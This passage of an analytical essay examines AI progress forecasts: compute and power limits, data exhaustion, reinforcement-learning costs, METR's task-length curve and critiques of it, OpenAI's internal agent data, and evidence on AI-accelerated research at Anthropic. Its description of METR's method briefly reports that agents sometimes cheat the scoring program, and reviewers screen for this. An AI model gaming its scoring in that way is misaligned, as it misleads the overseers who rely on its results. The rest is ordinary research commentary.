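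Electricity is less of a limit. At current chip sales, AI would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase by 2030 would take that to 40%. Building so many power plants would take years, and regulation or a lack of skilled workers could delay them. But electricity is a small fraction of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford two or three times the current price. They can also split a training run between data centres, which reduces the power each site needs.

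A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, so present plans largely determine what will be running at the end of 2028. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would be about 6 million by then, so it will fall behind that trend unless somebody opens a larger site first.

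### Money and politics

The leading developers were still increasing their spending rapidly in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

The companies that build most of the data centres have less room to expand. In June, Epoch AI projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw on reserves, borrow or sell shares, so growth would depend more on investors' confidence. The leading AI companies' revenue is only about a tenth of the industry's investment, although many of the new chips serve other businesses. Still, a case study of Anthropic in August found that financing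 was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

Political decisions could interrupt growth that is physically and financially possible. Epoch AI lists tight regulation, a change in investor sentiment, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a break in the trends. 80,000 Hours also treats deliberate regulation as one of the main reasons progress might be slower, and its forecast excludes a major pause. An invasion of Taiwan would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories and stop the supply of new leading AI chips. In February 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030. Developers could keep using their existing chips, but replacing the factories would take a couple of years even with an enormous effort.

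A growth curve contains no information about any of these events. The 2027 forecasts for superhuman AI researchers do not account for a deliberate slowdown, so an unconditional date also requires an estimate of how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last.

### Whether the data will run out

Training sets for leading language models have grown about 2.7-fold a year, much faster than the supply of human-written text. Before 2025, many forecasters expected a shortage of text to stop AI progress. According to the Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI had earlier estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that models would exhaust them between 2026 and 2032.

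Epoch AI's 2025 report puts the stock of public human-written text between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens. If training datasets grew 2.7-fold a year from the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3 in 2024, they would use up the lower amount in 2026 and the higher one in 2028.

When demand grows this fast, a larger stock of data would delay the shortage only briefly. Developers can train a model on the same text repeatedly, although the model learns less from each additional pass. Even if four passes were as good as four times as much text, they would delay the shortage by only 17 months. Images, audio and video might enlarge the stock tenfold, which would delay the shortage by 28 months if models learned as much from them as from text.

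Progress continued into 2026 because developers turned to reinforcement learning, in which models produce much of their own training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek used an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human material to train its R1 model to reason, and the model generated trillions more from that material. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were already generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year. That is more than twice the size of the Llama 3 training set, though most of it was ordinary output for users.

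When a model generates training data for tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, the check keeps wrong answers out of the data. Otherwise, another model may have to judge the answers, and its mistakes can enter the data. A model can also learn only from solutions it has some chance of finding, so abilities far outside its original training may stay out of reach.

Pretraining on human text also still helps. Anthropic's Mythos model was well ahead of the trend on a set of benchmarks, and 80,000 Hours says the leading explanation is a much larger pretraining run. Replacing human text with synthetic data increases the demand for compute, however, because generating the data requires many attempts at each problem. The data shortage is most serious for work that leaves few written records and has no quick test of success, which is also where critics find current models weakest.

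### What more reinforcement learning would cost

Reinforcement learning has its own scaling problem. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, calculated in October 2025 what it would cost to scale it up by as much again as developers already had. The calculation has four steps:

1. On a mathematics test, letting OpenAI's o1 use 100 times as much compute to think raised its score from about 20% to 80%.
2. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At half the slope, going from 20% to 80% takes 100², or 10,000, times as much.
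3. Each new generation of GPT models up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Other studies suggest that a similar gain takes about 1,000 times as much compute for thinking.
4. The same gain from reinforcement learning therefore takes 1,000², or a million, times as much.

Ord estimates that developers had increased the compute used for reinforcement learning about a millionfold, but from such a small base that the total cost of training at most doubled. In July 2025, xAI indicated that Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From that level, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would make the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Another millionfold increase would take a million data centres the size of the one that trained Grok 4 and five years of the world's electricity production.

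This estimate assumes that methods stay the same and that a pattern from a few OpenAI models holds far beyond the measured range. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that OpenAI's chart has few data points and no numbers on its horizontal axis. In one smaller experiment, a better training method more than doubled the slope. Doubling the slope would reduce the required increase in compute from a millionfold to a thousandfold (the square root of a million). If compute for reinforcement learning grew fivefold a year, a millionfold increase would take 8.6 years and a thousandfold increase would take 4.3 years.

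Ord also concluded that further gains would come mainly from letting models think for longer, which makes every use more expensive. Epoch AI replies that the cost of a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, in April 2025 o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Small, cheap models tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so the saving on real work may be smaller.

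Reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute, so Ord was right that cheap growth would end, but AI has kept improving. The leading ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year. The cost estimate is a good argument against relying on the 2025 methods alone, but developers have also improved those methods and trained larger base models.

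### By 2030 or much later

If compute and research staff grow rapidly until about 2030 and slowly afterwards, the chance of AGI arriving in any given year is higher before 2030 than after. 80,000 Hours therefore expects that either AI will become able to sustain its own progress between about 2028 and 2032, or progress will slow down.

Suppose that nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, and that each further tenfold increase is equally likely to be enough. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a tenfold increase takes slightly less than a year. If growth slows to 2.25-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes almost three years, and the chance of reaching AGI in a given year falls by about two-thirds.

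The slower rate follows from the limits on chips and people. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it increases 144-fold in two years. If physical compute grows only 1.5-fold a year but efficiency still improves threefold, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the same increase takes 3.3 years. 80,000 Hours estimates three to five years.

Efficiency gains could slow as well, because each improvement is harder to find than the last and developers have relied on ever more researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025, and such growth will eventually exhaust the supply of qualified people. If efficiency and computing power each grow only 1.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 2.25-fold a year and the 144-fold increase takes 6.1 years. This is within the five to seven years that 80,000 Hours expects if both inputs slow dramatically.

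The next table shows when AI would reach various thresholds if effective compute grew twelvefold a year from the end of 2026 until growth slowed at the start of 2030.

| Effective compute required, relative to the end of 2026 | No slowdown | 4.5-fold a year from 2030 | 2.25-fold a year from 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | Autumn 2029 | Autumn 2029 | Autumn 2029 |
| 10,000 times | Autumn 2030 | Early 2031 | Early 2032 |
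| 100,000 times | Summer 2031 | Autumn 2032 | Early 2035 |
| 1,000,000 times | Summer 2032 | Spring 2034 | Late 2037 |

If AI narrowly misses a threshold by 2030, it would still reach it within a year or two. A threshold would be reached much later only if it were far beyond the 2030 level and efficiency gains slowed along with compute growth. The slowdown in compute growth might also come after 2030. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion in five years, and chipmakers could expand much faster if AI brought in trillions of dollars in revenue. AI that can do research would ease the shortage of researchers, but not necessarily the shortage of compute for experiments.

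A shortage of inputs such as computing power or electricity delays a singularity by slowing AI progress generally, but it also raises prices and gives companies a reason to build more. An ability that AI lacks can also cause delay, because it can hold back automation even if every input keeps growing on trend.

Prices in early 2026 suggested that chips were scarce. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the cost of renting computing power rose by about 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. Customers evidently wanted to run more AI than the available chips could handle, but their uses do not necessarily require the abilities needed to automate research.

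The two kinds of delay can also combine. If a missing ability requires 100 times as much effective compute, it will arrive in less than two years if effective compute grows twelvefold a year, but in almost six if it grows 2.25-fold a year. If the ability requires a new idea, extra compute helps only by allowing more attempts to find it, so the growth rate of compute does not determine when the ability arrives.

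## Whether the task-length curve measures the ability that matters

More compute brings a singularity closer only if it produces the abilities that AI research needs. The most influential evidence that it does is METR's time-horizon curve, which tracks the length, in hours, of the software tasks that leading models can complete. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), argues that the curve is badly misleading because AI handles far shorter tasks than this in real research at OpenAI and Google. The dispute is partly about how to interpret METR's hours.

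### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues. The calculation has four steps:

1. METR times people on each task. It hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, usually collects about four attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (For attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.)
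2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks, normally six times each, and a program scores the results. Reviewers then look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which this curve crosses 50% and 80%.

If p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes, the fitted curve is:

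ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how much the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% success rate, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80%, the odds are four to one, and the horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. The table shows the curve's predictions with this β for an agent with a two-hour horizon.

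| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success varies from one task to another. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

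The statisticians Drew Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. Agents got the same result on every attempt at a task 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Copies of an agent tend to fail on the same tasks, so running more of them helps less than would be expected from a 50% success rate.

The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% one. METR (2026) explains in a January note on the method's limitations that a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. If an agent improves only on very hard tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall even though the agent has not become worse at any task.

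### Why the doubling time fell

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, gives the doubling time of about four months. METR had revised 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but this made little difference.

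The next table gives the doubling time in days for both sets of tasks.

| Models included | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Two changes shorten the doubling time from 196 days to 131. Leaving out the models from before 2023 takes off 31 days, and changing the tasks takes off another 34. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, and both effects made the line steeper. METR considers the new set better, but thinks its mix of difficulty is slightly different. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the two sets share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

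By spring 2026, the enlarged set of tasks was also too easy for the best models. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The newsletter Understanding AI noted after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

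The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) gives a doubling time of 3.6 months in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* and says models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

A doubling time of seven months means 3.3-fold growth a year, 131 days means 6.9-fold, and 3.6 months means tenfold. These figures come from different tasks and different groups of models, so they do not establish a steady acceleration. January's estimate for models released since 2024 was 89 days, or 2.9 months, which is already shorter than the November figure. There is good evidence that time horizons have grown faster since 2023 than before, but it does not show that the doubling time is still shrinking.

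The past record is also consistent with several futures. Jonas Moss, in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted four growth models to the results from the 228 tasks. All four fit equally well and give similar values for the past, but their forecasts diverge sharply. METR had found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That is a good reason to use an exponential for short forecasts, but a weaker reason to use it for long ones.

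### Errors in the human times

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may come from a few attempts or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler's November reanalysis, which found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. This widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%. The possible error of a factor of 2.3 would occur if all the human times were wrong in the same direction by the typical difference between two people.

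The doubling time changes so little because a constant percentage error does not affect it. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the curve moves up without becoming steeper. Only a percentage error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope.

METR also averages completion times from successful attempts only. People who would have needed the longest are more likely to give up or fail, so the average makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Taking the failures into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. If METR also gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, their speed would make the longest tasks look too short, and horizons would have grown faster than the curve shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias with METR's public data.

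METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by re-estimating the time horizons of 26 AI systems from the same 228 tasks, but they estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. The assumption holds roughly for most of the range, but difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task is therefore not much harder for an AI than a 3-minute one, and going from 3 minutes to 30 is easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The correction mainly affects six systems with horizons of 2–15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the two methods nearly agree.

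Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They calculated an ability score for each system from its results on all the tasks, without converting it into minutes. Once rescaled, these scores almost exactly match METR's curve. The curve can therefore be a good record of how quickly models have improved at these tasks, even if the conversion into human time is imperfect.

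The conversion becomes a bigger problem when forecasters extend the curve to tasks that take months. The longest tasks in the data take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty must keep rising at the same rate beyond that. Difficulty could level off again for a stretch, perhaps because a month-long project needs few skills that a week-long one does not. The time horizon would then jump without a comparable gain in ability. If difficulty instead rose faster, the time horizon would grow little even as ability improved. The extrapolations to a working year assume that neither happens.

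*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that METR's curve rises too slowly, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. It replaces the fixed 50% threshold with the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. On this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months over a period in which the ordinary 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months. The comparison with people is attractive, but the result is fragile because it depends on the task length at which the success rates of models and people cross. Both rates fall as tasks get longer, and if they fall at similar speeds, a small change in either moves the crossing point a long way. A tester who gave up on a long task may also have finished it if given more time or pay.

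### Clean tasks and judgement

METR designs its tasks so that a stranger can understand them and a program can score them. Most jobs have neither feature. METR rates tasks on sixteen factors that make work messy, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on the messier tasks, and METR later found that agents also did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole.

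METR times people who have little background knowledge of the task, much like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone already familiar with the project works faster. Suppose a freelancer needs two hours for a software repair that the regular maintainer could make in 40 minutes. An agent that can only just make the repair has a two-hour horizon by METR's measure, but a 40-minute horizon if the task is measured by the maintainer's time.

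The level of the curve also varies between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. METR found no area where growth was clearly slower than exponential. In video understanding, however, the length of the video hardly predicted whether a model would succeed, so a time horizon had little meaning.

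These comparisons tested little research judgement, so METR added tasks that test it for its November update. In one task, models designed evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

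This is a second-hand account, so the exact count of useful evaluations deserves less weight than the general result. A score of zero is also hard to interpret without knowing how often a person's first proposal would satisfy the same judges. But designing an evaluation is ordinary work for an AI researcher. It requires choosing a question worth asking, finding a task that answers it and anticipating how a model might cheat. The result also agrees with METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), which found that agents inside AI companies could finish software projects requiring days or weeks of expert work when progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an adversary.

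Scoring philosophical arguments is further from AI research, but it is a useful test of whether training on checkable tasks improves judgement in general. If it does, models that can do a week of programming should also be good at recognizing weak arguments. The November results suggest that any improvement is limited, although a single round of tests can't show whether the gap between the two skills is closing.

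### What the companies' own data show

Naam compares the benchmark extrapolations with agents' success on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The company figures are the lengths of internal tasks, in human working time, that agents complete with 80% success. The benchmark figures are METR time horizons predicted from models' ECI scores rather than measured directly.

| Benchmark-based estimate at 80% success | Compared with OpenAI's figure | Compared with Google's figure |
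|---|---|---|
| ECI conversion for the matching model | 33 times | 41 times |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| ECI conversion for the leading edge on 1 September | 133 times | 177 times |

The last row uses an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing that by 133 and 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The first row is the fairer comparison because it uses the model that produced the company's data. Using the estimated leading edge instead makes the gap about four times as large, even though the companies' figures stay the same.

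The 26.7-hour estimate is also much higher than others. Todd put the 80% horizon of the best models in September at roughly three hours. Using his estimate, the gaps would be about 15 for OpenAI and 20 for Google. These are still large, but they would surprise most forecasters much less than 133 and 177.

OpenAI's data come from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a report on how coding agents speed up its research and where they remain weak. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's main results. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 23% without human intervention in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

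These four numbers are enough for a rough version of METR's calculation. The horizons below come from placing each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and fitting the logistic equation to each month's numbers.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 hours | 18 hours | 3 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
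| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon for October is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio, and it has hardly grown. Naam reports the same slow growth from June to October and takes it as evidence that AI is improving much more slowly than the forecasts assume. But in the same data, the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months. Agents became much better at long tasks, while their estimated reliability on short ones barely changed. In METR's results, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends.

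The 80% figures are also much less certain, because they lie outside the range of the data. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been two percentage points higher or lower, the 80% horizon would be between 10 and 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours. A forecast of steady growth in the 50% horizon therefore agrees reasonably well with what happened inside OpenAI, but there is much less support for a forecast that agents will soon do long tasks reliably.

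Even at 50% success, OpenAI's 2.2 hours is far below METR's working week of 40 hours, which is about 18 times as long. Part of the difference is that OpenAI counts a task as a success only if the agent finishes without human intervention. A task on which a researcher corrects one mistake therefore counts as a failure, even if the agent saved the researcher most of a day's work. OpenAI also estimates how long each task would take a person, whereas METR times people on most of its tasks.

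In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because a system can complete some multi-day tasks while failing at most of them. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a model.

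An agent's success depends at least as much on the kind of work as on its length. OpenAI estimated that agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. On the October curve, a task would have to become about 40 times longer to produce the same drop. The two kinds of work may also differ in typical length, but a single time horizon for "AI research" averages over very unequal abilities.

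### Three objections to the comparison

Naam's article takes up three objections, and each of them could account for some of the gap.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) may be a poor basis for estimating task length. It isn't measured in hours, so the conversion relies on the past relationship between ECI scores and METR's time horizons. Each year, the leading ECI score has risen by 14 points and the time horizon has grown about tenfold, so roughly four points correspond to a doubling of the horizon. A small difference in score therefore makes a large difference to the estimated task length. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score relative to Claude Fable 5.1's is five points lower in software engineering than overall, which changes the estimated ratio of their horizons by a factor of about 2.3.

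An error in the ECI alone could explain a 33-fold gap only if it were about 21 points, several times the differences between leading models. But the ECI can summarize benchmarks accurately and still be a poor guide to performance on messy work. In that case, the objection explains Naam's result but doesn't refute it, because forecasters who use the same conversion have the same problem.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little of Anthropic's data because the company has not published comparable figures, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its study inside the company. Some evidence supports a lead. METR (2026) calls Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 did much better than GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's own work.

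Even if Anthropic's agents could handle real tasks four times as long as OpenAI's, the 33-fold difference would only shrink to about eightfold. METR bases its view of Mythos 5.2 mainly on information from Anthropic and on a task with an easily measured result, speeding up the training of a small language model. METR also thinks it unlikely that the model can fully automate AI research, but is not certain. A lead on verifiable tasks does not show how well Anthropic's models handle the work that holds agents back at OpenAI.

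The remaining objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a problem that lies in somebody else's system, or to make an unworkable idea work. METR tries to remove defective tasks from its tests, but a company's records include whatever its staff asked for. Impossible tasks matter most when the horizon is measured at a high success rate. If more than a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach 80% success, and its 80% horizon would be zero.

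If 10% of the tasks in OpenAI's October figures were impossible, excluding them would raise agents' success rates in the two groups from 46% and 35% to 51% and 39%, and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26. If 20% were impossible, the horizon would rise to 44 minutes, and a 33-fold gap would shrink to about 12-fold. Impossible tasks could explain much of the gap at 80%, but probably not all of it. They also cannot easily explain why agents do so much better at monitoring training runs than at writing code, unless impossible requests are far more common in coding.

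### What the slope supports and the level does not

The slope of METR's curve is good evidence that models have improved rapidly at software tasks with checkable results. It holds under changes to the human completion times and under a different statistical method. At a 50% success rate, OpenAI's internal data imply a doubling time of about five months, which is close to METR's estimates even though the tasks, the timing and the definition of success differ. This agreement makes the trend hard to attribute to METR's choice of tasks.

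The curve's level is much less useful. A horizon of one working week does not mean that a model can replace a researcher for a week. Forecasters often treat a horizon of a working month or year as the point where AI can automate research. They base that threshold on ordinary jobs but measure progress towards it in hours of METR's test tasks. If an hour of work inside an AI company is harder for an agent than an hour in METR's tests, the threshold is further along the curve than they assume.

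The slope also doesn't show how quickly judgement is improving. Screen-based computer use started from a much lower level than programming and improved at a similar rate, whereas self-driving improved several times more slowly. Research judgement could follow either pattern. METR's November tasks provide a starting point, but measuring the growth rate will require results from several generations of models.

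## Whether AI research done by AI speeds itself up

Whether automated AI research would lead to an intelligence explosion depends on whether better AI adds research effort faster than the remaining improvements become harder to find.

### The standard model

Ord starts from an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

For AI, A is the efficiency of the software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of compute. L is the amount of research labour, and δ sets how productive each researcher is.

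The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for crowding. It is at most 1 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent β (beta) is above zero because ideas get harder to find, so a fixed number of researchers improves software by a smaller percentage each year as it becomes more efficient. If β is 0.5, that percentage halves each time efficiency quadruples.

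Once AI does all the research, labour equals the compute available to run AI researchers, C, multiplied by their efficiency. Substituting L = CA gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With fixed compute, this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ > β and exponential if λ = β. If λ < β, growth slows down.

Suppose efficiency grows threefold a year at first. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.2 and efficiency in the equation becomes infinite after 4.6 years. With the two values swapped, r is 0.8 and growth slows to 1.8-fold a year after four years. Thorstad cites falling research productivity in other industries, which suggests that β is positive, but not that it exceeds λ for AI software.

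In the model, the number of copies of the same researcher grows, but the copies don't get smarter. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. But the model counts only the compute used to run the researchers. They also need compute to test their ideas, and a shortage of it could slow the loop no matter how many researchers there were.

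### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI research done by AI speeds itself up comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees interviewed about fifteen people and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

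METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR's overall estimate is that progress is twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with 1.3 and 3 times as fast also plausible.

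Part of the acceleration could be a single jump. The LessWrong forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could support a jump with no lasting change of pace, but argues that the scores of unreleased models contradict this. A jump from one larger model speeds up later improvements only if that model also helps with the research.

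METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers reported "signs of life". AI has mostly made human researchers faster, so the standard model's assumption that AI does all the work does not yet hold.

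Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. Bot Mutiny lists material that METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

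METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement is some evidence of METR's independence, but it does not replace the missing data. The published scores support a real acceleration at Anthropic, but the claim that AI caused most of it depends largely on METR's judgement.

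### From twofold progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra estimates by how much in three steps:

1. Training compute, one of the two factors in effective compute, did not grow faster than before, so better algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.
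2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If they matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Maintaining the new pace after several months takes more labour than reaching it did, so Cotra settles on about tenfold, while stressing that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

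Tenfold labour here means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would get in each other's way.

Anthropic's employees reported a similar figure in informal polls on the company's chat system, putting their own speed-up at about 12 in October 2026. METR rightly treats these polls as very loose evidence. In a 2025 METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

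Four months before the assessment appeared, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated how much AI had raised researchers' output from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce, which had risen eightfold per person. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, their output would rise 2.8-fold, the square root of eight. If AI also writes wordier code, the figure could be closer to two. Kwa used a formula in which research progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so with compute fixed, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. This is well below Cotra's tenfold, mostly because Kwa's formula leaves out the first step. Tripling the rate at which algorithms improve would take 7.4 times as much labour.

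Tadepalli finds such numbers implausible. Under the same formula, if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its compute for experiments than give up its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep using the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30%. That implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. This figure leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already gave, and it comes from a different company. But the researchers had to consider what they would give up for the speed-up, so their answers are probably a better guide than a poll in which people estimate the multiple directly.

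If AI did not speed researchers up that much, something else must explain part of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experimental compute. If experimental compute had grown to twice its usual level, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast. Anthropic would have had a strong reason to expand it, since faster researchers can make use of more experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, concludes that once this compute is counted, AI explains less than half of the acceleration.

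Companies may run the extra experiments because AI has improved, so the experiments could still count as part of the feedback. But a company has to buy more chips or take them from other work, and both are slower than copying software. An acceleration that depends on experimental compute is therefore harder to sustain.

Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year assumes that the acceleration compounds. In a simple version of the calculation, Anthropic made about as much progress in the last year as it would have made in two years at the old rate. If each further advance of that size takes half as long as the one before, the next takes six months, the one after that takes three months, and the total approaches one year. If each advance is instead m times as fast as the last, the total is 1/(m − 1) years.

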